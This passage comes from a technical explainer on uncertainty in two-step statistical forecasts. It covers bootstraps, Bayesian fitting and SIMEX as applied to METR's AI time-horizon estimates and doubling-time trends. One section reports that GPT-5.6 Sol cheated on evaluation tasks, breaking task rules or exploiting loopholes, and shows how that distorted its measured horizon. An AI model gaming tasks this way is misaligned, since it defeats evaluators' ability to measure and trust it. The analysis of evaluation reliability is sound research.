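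A hierarchical bootstrap resamples each level of the data in turn, first the groups, then the items within each chosen group, then the attempts at each chosen item. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) applies it to recordings of many neurons in several animals over repeated trials. A simpler version, the cluster bootstrap, resamples only the groups and keeps all the data within each.

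The hierarchical bootstrap can count error from the first fit twice, because the differences between groups already include that error and resampling within groups adds it again. This is the same mistake described earlier for the seven models.

Simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) fit this explanation. The task was to estimate a text classifier's accuracy from several texts per person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in 94.7% of samples with the hierarchical bootstrap and 91.7% with the cluster bootstrap. Both versions included a small correction for accuracies near 100%. With about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were too wide. Based on the simulated variances, the double count adds about a fifth to the variance with 30 texts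 per person and about half with three.

The models in an AI benchmark usually all attempt the same tasks, so the data form a grid of models and tasks, which complicates resampling. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) cites a proof that no resampling method from a very broad class gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of such a grid's average. Resampling single cells in a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, for example, would understate the part of the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

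A better approach is to resample the rows and columns independently and keep the cells where they cross, as in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). Owen and Eckles show that this overstates the variance by a factor of at most about three, and usually much less. For time horizons, the analyst draws one new sample of tasks in each round and uses it for every model. If each model had a different sample, the error from task selection would appear independent across models, when in fact it shifts their horizons together.

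No bootstrap works well with very few groups. If the groups are four temperatures, only 35 different resamples are possible, and one draw in 64 picks the same temperature four times, so no line can be fitted. For the average of four groups, a simple percentile interval is roughly half as wide as the correct t interval.

### One-step Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian hierarchical model estimates both curves and the scatter between groups together. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) divides such models into a data level, a process level and a prior level. For a two-step forecast, these are:

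- Data: the raw observations in group i scatter around the first curve, which has parameter θᵢ.
- Process: θᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean a + b·xᵢ and variance τ².
- Prior: a, b and τ have distributions that express what the analyst knew beforehand.

The computer then produces thousands of joint draws of all the unknowns. To forecast at x*, the analyst calculates a + b·x* for each draw. For a prediction interval, the analyst also adds a new random deviation with variance τ² to each result. Groups with more precise estimates automatically get more weight, and the draws preserve the correlations between the unknowns. The model also averages over plausible values of τ, which avoids the false certainty that results when a negative estimate of τ² is set to zero.

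The Bayesian version is slower to compute, the analyst has to check that the computation has converged, and the results depend on the prior when data are scarce. The prior can help, and *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses it to steady the estimates for benchmark tasks with few questions. But with four or seven groups, the assumed distribution of τ can largely determine the width of the forecast. Non-Bayesian versions also have trouble with few groups. Kulkarni, Wang and Bertozzi (2022), in *Analyzing nested experimental designs*, note that studies using these models usually have more than 20 groups, while biomedical experiments most often have three to five. They cite simulations in which the models' false-positive rates were wrong with so few groups.

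The *Salmonella* study compares a one-step Bayesian fit with a two-step one on real data. It used 32 survival curves from broth at nine temperatures between 55 and 80 °C, and held back the 72 °C data for checking. The first model was a straight line for the logarithm of the surviving population, and the second was an exponential relation between killing rate and temperature. The uniform priors added little information.

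In the one-step fit, which they call global, the researchers estimated everything from the counts. For the two-step fit, they estimated a distribution of killing rates at each of the eight remaining temperatures, drew 100 rates from each distribution, and fitted the exponential curve to all 800. The two-step predictions were more uncertain. Most observations at 72 °C fell within the one-step fit's 95% prediction intervals.

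Pooling the draws passes on the first-fit uncertainty, but it also treats 800 computer-generated rates as 800 measurements. Increasing the draws from 100 to 1,000 per temperature would make b and c look about three times as precise without any new measurements. A sounder procedure is to draw one rate per temperature, fit a curve to the eight rates, and repeat. The spread of the curves then reflects the first-fit error, but the analyst must still add the scatter between temperatures.

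The narrower range from the one-step fit may also be too narrow. The model had one scatter term for individual observations but lacked the τ that a full hierarchical model would include for variation between whole curves or temperatures, so it treated repeated counts from the same culture as independent.

The study also shows how an error in a rate builds up over time. At 65 °C, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the predicted log₁₀ count grew roughly in proportion to time, from 1.7 units after 0.1 hours to 5.2 units after 0.3 hours. The median time to eliminate about 10 million bacteria per millilitre was 0.40 hours, with a range of 0.24 to 0.60 hours. The paper gives these times in minutes, but its killing rates imply hours.

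### Wrong curves and changed processes

All six methods assume the chosen curve has the right form. Every draw from an exponential trend is another exponential trend, and every bootstrap round refits the same equation. A τ term can account for some of the misfit within the data, but it models that misfit as independent scatter. Such scatter doesn't grow as the forecast extends further from the data, as the gap between the two curves did in the bioreactor example.

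Akkermans and colleagues left this error out of their test by fitting the same equations that had generated the data. For real microbes, they expect the true uncertainty to exceed the computed bounds. When populations are small, differences between individual cells add more variation, and differences between strains add still more.

The forecaster can repeat the calculation with several plausible curves and show the results separately. To allow for a future change in the process, the forecaster has to add an assumption from outside the fit, such as a stated probability that the trend will speed up or stall.

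### Which method to use

When raw data are available, a one-step hierarchical model is the best choice, once the forecaster has checked the curves by eye with a two-step fit. If there are 20 or more groups, a bootstrap that matches the structure of the data is a good alternative and requires fewer assumptions about distributions. With only a handful of groups, the forecaster should borrow τ from similar data where possible.

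A forecaster who has the second fit's parameters and their covariance should use joint Monte Carlo draws and report percentiles. The sigma point method is better if each model run is slow, and linear approximation is fine as a quick check when the forecast is nearly linear. If the covariance matrix instead describes the first-fit estimates, the forecaster should use it in the second fit, adding τ² to each variance and weighting the points by the inverse of the resulting matrix. This accounts for both unequal precision and shared error.

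A forecaster who has only published point estimates can still fit an ordinary regression to them. The regression's usual range, calculated with the t multiplier, is reasonable if the estimates are about equally precise and the forecaster adds an allowance for error the estimates share.

Sometimes a paper gives the slope and intercept of an unweighted line with their standard errors, but not the correlation between them. The forecaster can calculate it from the x-values alone:

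correlation = −x̄/√(x̄² + Sxx/n)

For the four mushroom temperatures, this gives a correlation of −0.87 between the slope and the height of the line at 0 °C. If a paper gives only the equation of the line, without the data points or standard errors, none of these methods can produce an interval, and the forecaster must get the data or use an error estimate from a comparable study.

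## The first fit in AI time horizons

METR estimates an AI model's time horizon by condensing roughly 1,800 passes and failures into two numbers. The horizon is fairly stable for a model whose success rate falls to 50% well inside the range of task lengths. For the strongest models of 2026, defensible choices about the curve, the human task times and the scoring can change the horizon substantially, and most of the alternatives METR tried lower it.

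### From passes and failures to a curve

The task collection behind METR's 2026 estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps from a software developer's day, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes about three seconds. Another 157 belong to HCAST, a varied set of software tasks. The other five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and METR gives each a fixed length of eight hours.

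METR measures a task's length by timing paid, skilled professionals as they attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempt each task and that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate.

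Each AI model attempts each task six to eight times, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits this curve to the results:

p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is 50%), and β is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β. With a slope of 0.6, a task a quarter as long as the horizon has odds of 2.3 to 1, or a 70% chance.

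Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. With h = 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Increasing the slope to 0.7 raises the 80% horizon to about 1.7 hours, although the 50% horizon stays the same. METR mentions in its January post that if an AI model gets better at tasks it usually fails, its 80% horizon can go down, because the curve becomes shallower.

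The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The curve describes a model's average success rate over tasks of a given length, so a 50% rate doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on every task, or even on a typical one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

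### What the bootstrap covers

METR calculates the 95% interval for each AI model's time horizon using a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Resampling whole tasks matters because repeated attempts at one task mostly have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent and succeeded with the probabilities given by the fitted curves, all of an AI model's attempts at a task would agree in about 60% of cases. They actually agree in 83% of cases, so eight attempts often provide little more information than one.

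The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, the logistic curve as the right form, and METR's scoring of each attempt as correct. Errors in any of these can shift the estimate without widening the interval.

### Failures on very short tasks

METR examined several of these omissions in its March 2026 post, mainly for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. One problem is that AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, while a logistic curve with a realistic slope gives such failures almost no probability.

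Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1. The curve gives it a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task. Such a failure would reduce the log-likelihood by 6.6, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a 12-hour task, so it counts as much as nine or ten failures at the horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the chance of that failure rises to 1.9% and the reduction falls to 4.0, so a failure on an easy task makes the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve through the results on medium-length tasks declines more slowly, which makes the 50% horizon longer and the 80% horizon shorter.

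METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The mistaken setting that METR corrected in March worked in a similar way. It controlled a regularization penalty, proportional to β², that pulled every slope towards zero. METR has since made the penalty too small to have any practical effect.

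### Other curves and a common slope

METR also fitted about ten alternatives to the standard curve. One capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimized squared errors instead of maximizing the likelihood, or averaged the results of tasks with similar lengths. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. The horizons of other models generally varied less. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

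METR compared the methods by cross-validation. It left out one task family at a time, fitted each method to the other families, and predicted each AI model's results on the one left out. A logistic curve with one slope for all the AI models predicted best on both of METR's error measures. METR's figures imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI models and a different way of splitting the data. The common slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 scores. A strong model fails few tasks of any length, so its slope is hard to estimate from its own data alone. Including the other models' results makes the estimate more stable.

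A common slope also makes METR's first fits less separate, because all the models' raw data determine β together, as in one-step fitting, and only h is specific to each model. But an error in β then affects every horizon. If the common slope is too shallow, it will tend to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which steepens the trend.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

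All these logistic fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption by estimating a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty, using the same curve for all the AI models. The curve was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale for most task lengths, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one.

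Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than the common-slope logistic curve on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of those models the new horizon was outside METR's original 95% interval.

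METR had also tried flexible curves, without success, but it fitted a separate one for each of 26 AI models. A few hundred tasks can support one flexible curve much better than 26 separate ones.

Nguyen and Fithian's fit also estimates a general ability score for each AI model without converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons from the logistic fit. A straight line through METR's points may therefore describe growth in overall ability more accurately than growth in task length.

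### Five tasks worth several hours

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained on them. Removing these 34 tasks changes most AI models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of its problems, and Opus 4.6 passed every one. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench material. Opus 4.6 had also done well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's horizon. All five RE-Bench problems are eight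 hours long, so they are in the part of the curve that determines whether Opus 4.6's horizon is closer to 7 hours or 12.

### Noise in the human times

Human time is on the horizontal axis of the first fit, so noise in the time measurements flattens the curve. METR estimated the noise by comparing different people's times on the same task. About 80% of individual times fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging the times from four successful attempts would reduce the factor to about 1.6.

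Suppose every recorded task length were as inaccurate as a researcher's estimate. Tasks listed at two hours would then include some that take half an hour and some that take eight hours, so success would fall more gradually with recorded length than with true length. A true slope of 0.7 would appear as roughly 0.64. With a 12-hour horizon, this would lower the estimated 80% horizon from 1.7 to 1.4 hours.

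Noise in the recorded task times also tends to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, so passing those tasks overstates a model's ability. As a simple check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths can't explain the high estimates.

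### SIMEX

For a fuller correction, METR used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", in four steps:

1. Choose the size of the noise. METR assumed that the natural logarithm of a task's recorded time has a standard deviation of 0.78/√n if n people completed the task, and 1.05 if a researcher estimated the time. It treated the times for the single-step tasks as exact.
2. Add more noise of the same kind. For a chosen value of λ, multiply each human time by a random factor whose variance on the logarithmic scale is λ times the existing variance. METR made 200 such data sets for each λ.
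3. Refit the success curve to every data set and divide the new horizon by the original one.
4. Fit a curve through these ratios and extend it to λ = −1. The total noise is 1 + λ times the original, so at that point it is zero. METR used the curve exp(kλ).

The result for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, which is 36% below the uncorrected estimate. The 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

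The last step is an extrapolation, as METR warns, because adding noise to the original data can't make it less noisy. The result also depends on the form of the curve. METR's exponential gives a 36% reduction at λ = −1, which implies a 56% increase at λ = 1, where the noise variance is twice the original. A straight line through the same values at λ = 0 and λ = 1 would give a 56% reduction at λ = −1, or a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes.

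In simulations, adding roughly as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR therefore can't rule out a true reduction between 0 and 60%.

METR repeated the correction with four parametric curves and got horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Before correction, the horizons had ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. The agreement is only partly reassuring, since every result relies on the same noise assumptions and the same extrapolation. With one of the local-averaging methods, some noisy fits never crossed 50%, so METR couldn't calculate a corrected 50% horizon.

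The correction barely changed the 50% horizons of AI models released before Opus 4.5. In the second fit, reducing only the newest model's horizon by 36% would lower the last point by about two-thirds of a doubling and leave the early points unchanged. Noise in the human times can therefore distort the trend's slope even if it is random from task to task.

Leaving out failed human attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction. In the original METR data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. When someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer, but METR excludes the attempt, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

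The same analysis, published on the forum LessWrong under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every test. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

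### At the edge of the task collection

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit.

With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives an AI model with a 12-hour horizon a 37% chance of passing a 30-hour task, the longest in the collection. That chance rises only from 26% to 62% between horizons of 5.3 and 66 hours, the ends of Opus 4.6's interval. METR has just 31 tasks of eight hours or more with which to tell these horizons apart. The top of the interval is also more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the curve past the data.

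In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. A forecaster who enters this as exactly 16 hours will probably make the recent trend too shallow. A better second fit would treat 16 hours as a lower bound.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. R&D World gives the three estimates that followed:

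| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

Counting the runs in which Sol cheated as failures makes the horizon too short if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them makes the horizon too long if Sol cheats mostly when it is stuck, because this removes likely failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding them also loses data from some of the most informative tasks.

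The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. A bootstrap can't capture this spread because METR scores the attempts before resampling them. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also discloses in its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

Problems like these can affect which points the second fit can use. METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It attributes the gaps mostly to limited staff time. But if the strongest models are the hardest to measure, they will be missing from the trend more often than weaker ones.

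### Are the intervals wide enough?

METR's answer to doubts about its methods is that reasonable alternatives generally leave the horizons inside its wide confidence intervals. It considers the choice of tasks, which the intervals already reflect, the largest source of uncertainty. For Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Change |
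|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | |
| Passes on all tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h | −25% |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX | 5 h 20 min | −55% |
| The same, with success capped at 99.5% | 5 h 9 min | −57% |

Every change in the table lowers the estimate, so the interval is probably centred too high, even though each single change stays within it and only the last combination falls just below it. An interval for sampling error should move with the estimate. If it kept its proportions around the SIMEX result, it would run from about 3.4 to 42 hours. Correcting for failed human attempts would move it back up by an uncertain amount.

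Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. In an experiment, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. Horizons measured against maintainers' times would therefore be much shorter, and if the ratio grew with task length, the trend's slope would change too.

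Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, notes that the collection still has tasks long enough to measure AI models at an 80% success rate. This is true of Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is between one and two hours, far shorter than the longest tasks. However, 80% horizons are more sensitive to the choice of curve, so using them avoids the shortage of long tasks but makes the estimates depend more on the slope.

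METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public AI models' abilities in AI research. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

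The new collection includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Strong models may again fail enough of these tasks to put an upper limit on their horizons. But estimated times are noisier than measured ones, and Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking how well human time predicts difficulty as task collections grow. If difficulty levels off again among the longest tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability will look like a very large jump in the horizon.

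## The second fit in AI time horizons: doubling time and trend shape

METR's trend line fits past time horizons closely, but its slope more than doubles when METR leaves out the models from before 2024. Curves that bend upwards or downwards fit about as well as the line, but their forecasts differ by years.

### From slope to doubling time

With base-2 logarithms, the equation is

log₂ h = a + b × date

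Here h is an AI model's 50% horizon and b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 365/b days. Kwa and colleagues estimated a and b by ordinary least squares from 12 frontier models, which were among the most capable at their release. The estimated doubling time is 207 days, so b = 1.76 and the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter but double at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

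Only three of the 12 models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, date from before 2023, but they contribute about 70% of Sxx, the sum that determines how precisely the data fix the slope. METR argues in its January post on limitations that the slope hardly depends on whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. The leverage formula roughly confirms this. Lowering GPT-2's horizon from the estimated 2 seconds to 0.5 would shorten the doubling time to about 186 days, and raising it to 3 seconds would lengthen it to about 214 days, both within the published 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

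### One draw of tasks for all models, or one for each

To estimate that interval, Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of task families, tasks and runs. A joint bootstrap gives every AI model in a round the same resampled tasks, while a separate bootstrap resamples tasks for each model independently. Separate resampling makes the error that models share from task selection look like independent scatter.

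METR's descriptions don't make clear which method produced the trend's interval. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon because the models' errors are highly correlated. That reasoning only makes sense with a joint bootstrap. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, apparently from METR's staff, likewise attributes the wide intervals largely to the task suite and concludes that differences between models are generally significant. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes bootstrapping each model independently. That description concerns the intervals for single horizons, so METR may still have used a joint bootstrap for the trend.

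Suppose each of the 12 horizons has an error of a factor of 2 either way. A bootstrap that draws each model's error separately gives the slope a 95% range of about ±9%, however the errors are correlated. If the errors are a single shift shared by all the models, they should add nothing to the slope's uncertainty. If they are a pure tilt, growing steadily with distance from the average release date, they should add about ±30%. The published interval is roughly ±19%, which could come from a joint bootstrap with some tilt or from separate draws with much larger errors on the oldest models, so we can't tell from its width which method was used.

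The interval also leaves out the scatter of the models around the line, because the bootstrap keeps the same 12 models in every round. Kwa and colleagues report that the line explains at least 96% of the variance in the log horizons. With 12 points, the usual regression formula then gives the slope a range of at most ±14%. The two ranges count some of the same error, since the scatter already includes some first-fit error. Even adding them as if they were independent gives ±24%, which is small compared with the effect of choosing a different period.

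### Doubling times for different periods

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time for three periods, using its enlarged task set. The last column below shows when a trend starting from Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025) would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours).

| Data | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth over three years | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
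| 2019–2025, original paper | 207 days | 166–240 | 39 times | September 2028 |
| Full series, January 2026 | 196 days | not given | 48 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 330 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | not given | 5,000 times | February 2027 |

The doubling-time interval for 2019–2025 starts at 166 days and the interval since 2023 ends at 161, so they don't overlap. Each interval allows for error within one set of data but not for the choice of starting year. That choice moves the projected date of a one-month time horizon by about a year and a half, since only five doublings remain. It also changes the projected growth over three years by a factor of more than 100.

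The new task collection shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, but left the full-series estimate at 196 days. METR did not measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 again, so the new full series reuses their old horizons. METR describes the shorter doubling time as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a 26% higher growth rate.

This change is an example of tilt, because the early end of the line went down and the late end went up. In the new collection, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Part of the change may also come from the choice of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

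METR notes that 131 days is inside the old collection's interval of 129 to 211, but explains that this interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The new collection kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, 53 of them with revised descriptions or times, so a shift to the edge of the interval is more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new. METR thinks the new tasks likely have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

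Later estimates of the doubling time since 2023 have changed very little. Poleg, whose chart uses METR's results file up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the full series.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A steeper slope in recent years could be a lasting acceleration, a temporary one or partly an artefact of the tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 40% in METR's series in October 2024 and by 90% in Epoch's own index of AI capabilities in April 2024. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

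Kwa and colleagues also considered this kind of training a likely reason for faster growth. They warned that the gain might be one-time, and that growth would then slow once developers had made the easy improvements. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects growth to slow in this way in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

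The tasks may explain some of the change, because a small gain in ability moves a model through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. AI models crossed most of that stretch in 2024. Between GPT-4o, at about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes in February 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every 80 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it doubled every 113 days. The flat stretch would produce this kind of slowdown, though two pairs of models are weak evidence.

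The shortest period also gives the least precise slope. In the 2025 paper, seven of the 12 models came out in 2024 or later, all within 11 months. With the same scatter around the line, the standard error of a slope fitted to those seven is about eight times that of a slope fitted to all 12. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the slope from the seven models and recommended a formal test for a change in slope. METR's January table gives no interval for the 89-day rate. For a forecast of a year or two, the 131-day rate is probably the safest choice, since it has a published interval and later data are consistent with it.

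### The 2025 forecast of a one-month horizon

The sensitivity analysis in the 2025 paper shows the effect of these choices with less data. The 80% interval was only about two years wide because none of the noise sources Kwa and colleagues tested made a doubling time much longer than eight months likely. The paper's discussion gives the range as mid-2028 to mid-2030, but the introduction extends it to mid-2031.

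Changing the period had a much larger effect. With the 2024–2025 trend alone, half the probability of reaching a one-month horizon fell in 2027 or even late 2026.

Kwa and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, to illustrate why the slope matters so much. Reaching a one-month horizon would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

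Horizons have since risen faster than the central forecast. That forecast reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 and doubles every 207 days, which implies about 2.6 hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, is 12 hours, or about 7.6 after correcting for noisy human times. Cotra noted the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but within weeks her own forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative" to her.

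One model above the line doesn't prove that the trend has changed. But if the time horizon grew from 12 hours at the old doubling time of 207 days, it would reach a month in spring 2028, slightly before the original 80% interval begins.

### Why METR uses a straight line

Kwa and colleagues tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve for the horizon itself, and both fitted poorly. They decided against curves with more parameters because 12 points that already lie close to a line leave little for another parameter to explain, and a flexible curve would be likely to fit noise. One candidate was

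log h = a + b × exp(c × date)

When c is very small, this curve is practically a straight line over the period of the data, so fitting it can rule out strong curvature but can't show that there is none.

The start of an S-shaped curve has the same ambiguity. METR calls a logistic curve a poor fit because there is no sign of a slowdown yet and because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The second reason is more important, since a logistic curve that has not begun to flatten fits just as well as an exponential, but its ceiling could be almost anywhere above the last point.

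Neither argument shows that exponential growth is the most likely future. Kwa and colleagues expect growth to become faster than exponential if developers build an AI that can do all expert work, because it could complete tasks of any length and its horizon would be infinite. They acknowledge that a long-term forecast may need a very wide interval, but they discuss possible changes in the trend only qualitatively. Their straight line is a sensible summary of the data, but its interval applies only if growth stays exponential.

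### Moss's one-step model

Kwa and colleagues also mention that their method loses information between its stages, and that an end-to-end analysis could use the data more efficiently. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, built such an analysis from the data in METR's January update. His Bayesian model estimates task difficulty, AI ability and the trend together:

p = σ(aᵢ(θₘ − dᵢ))

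Here p is the chance that AI model m completes task i, θₘ is the model's ability, dᵢ is the task's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete the task, but each task has a random deviation. Two one-hour tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, although they are equally hard in METR's first fit.

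Moss then fitted four functions relating ability to release date. A linear function gives exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic gives accelerating growth, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well, as measured by calibration and by a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a model predicts data left out of the fit.

The linear version has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This matches METR's estimate of 131 days for the trend since 2023, so the two-step method seems to have distorted the slope very little. Moss cautions that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

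The dates on which the 50% horizon reaches two thresholds depend much more on the shape:

| Trend in ability | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

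The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart at the nearer threshold and two and a half years apart at the farther one. Moss chose 125 years with the AI Futures forecasts in mind, which estimate when AI could automate coding.

These dates are not directly comparable with METR's, because Moss's month is probably a calendar month of about 730 hours, while METR's is 167 hours. Counting back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling gives a horizon at the end of 2025 of 3.6 hours with the longer month, but only 50 minutes with the shorter one. METR had measured about five hours, which is closer to the first figure. With METR's month, the linear forecast would move about nine months earlier, to December 2027.

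### Why a good fit can't settle the shape

The seven-model example, with its true trend of three doublings a year, shows how four different curves can fit so similarly. Let the trend curve slightly, by adding

c × ((x − x̄)² − 1)

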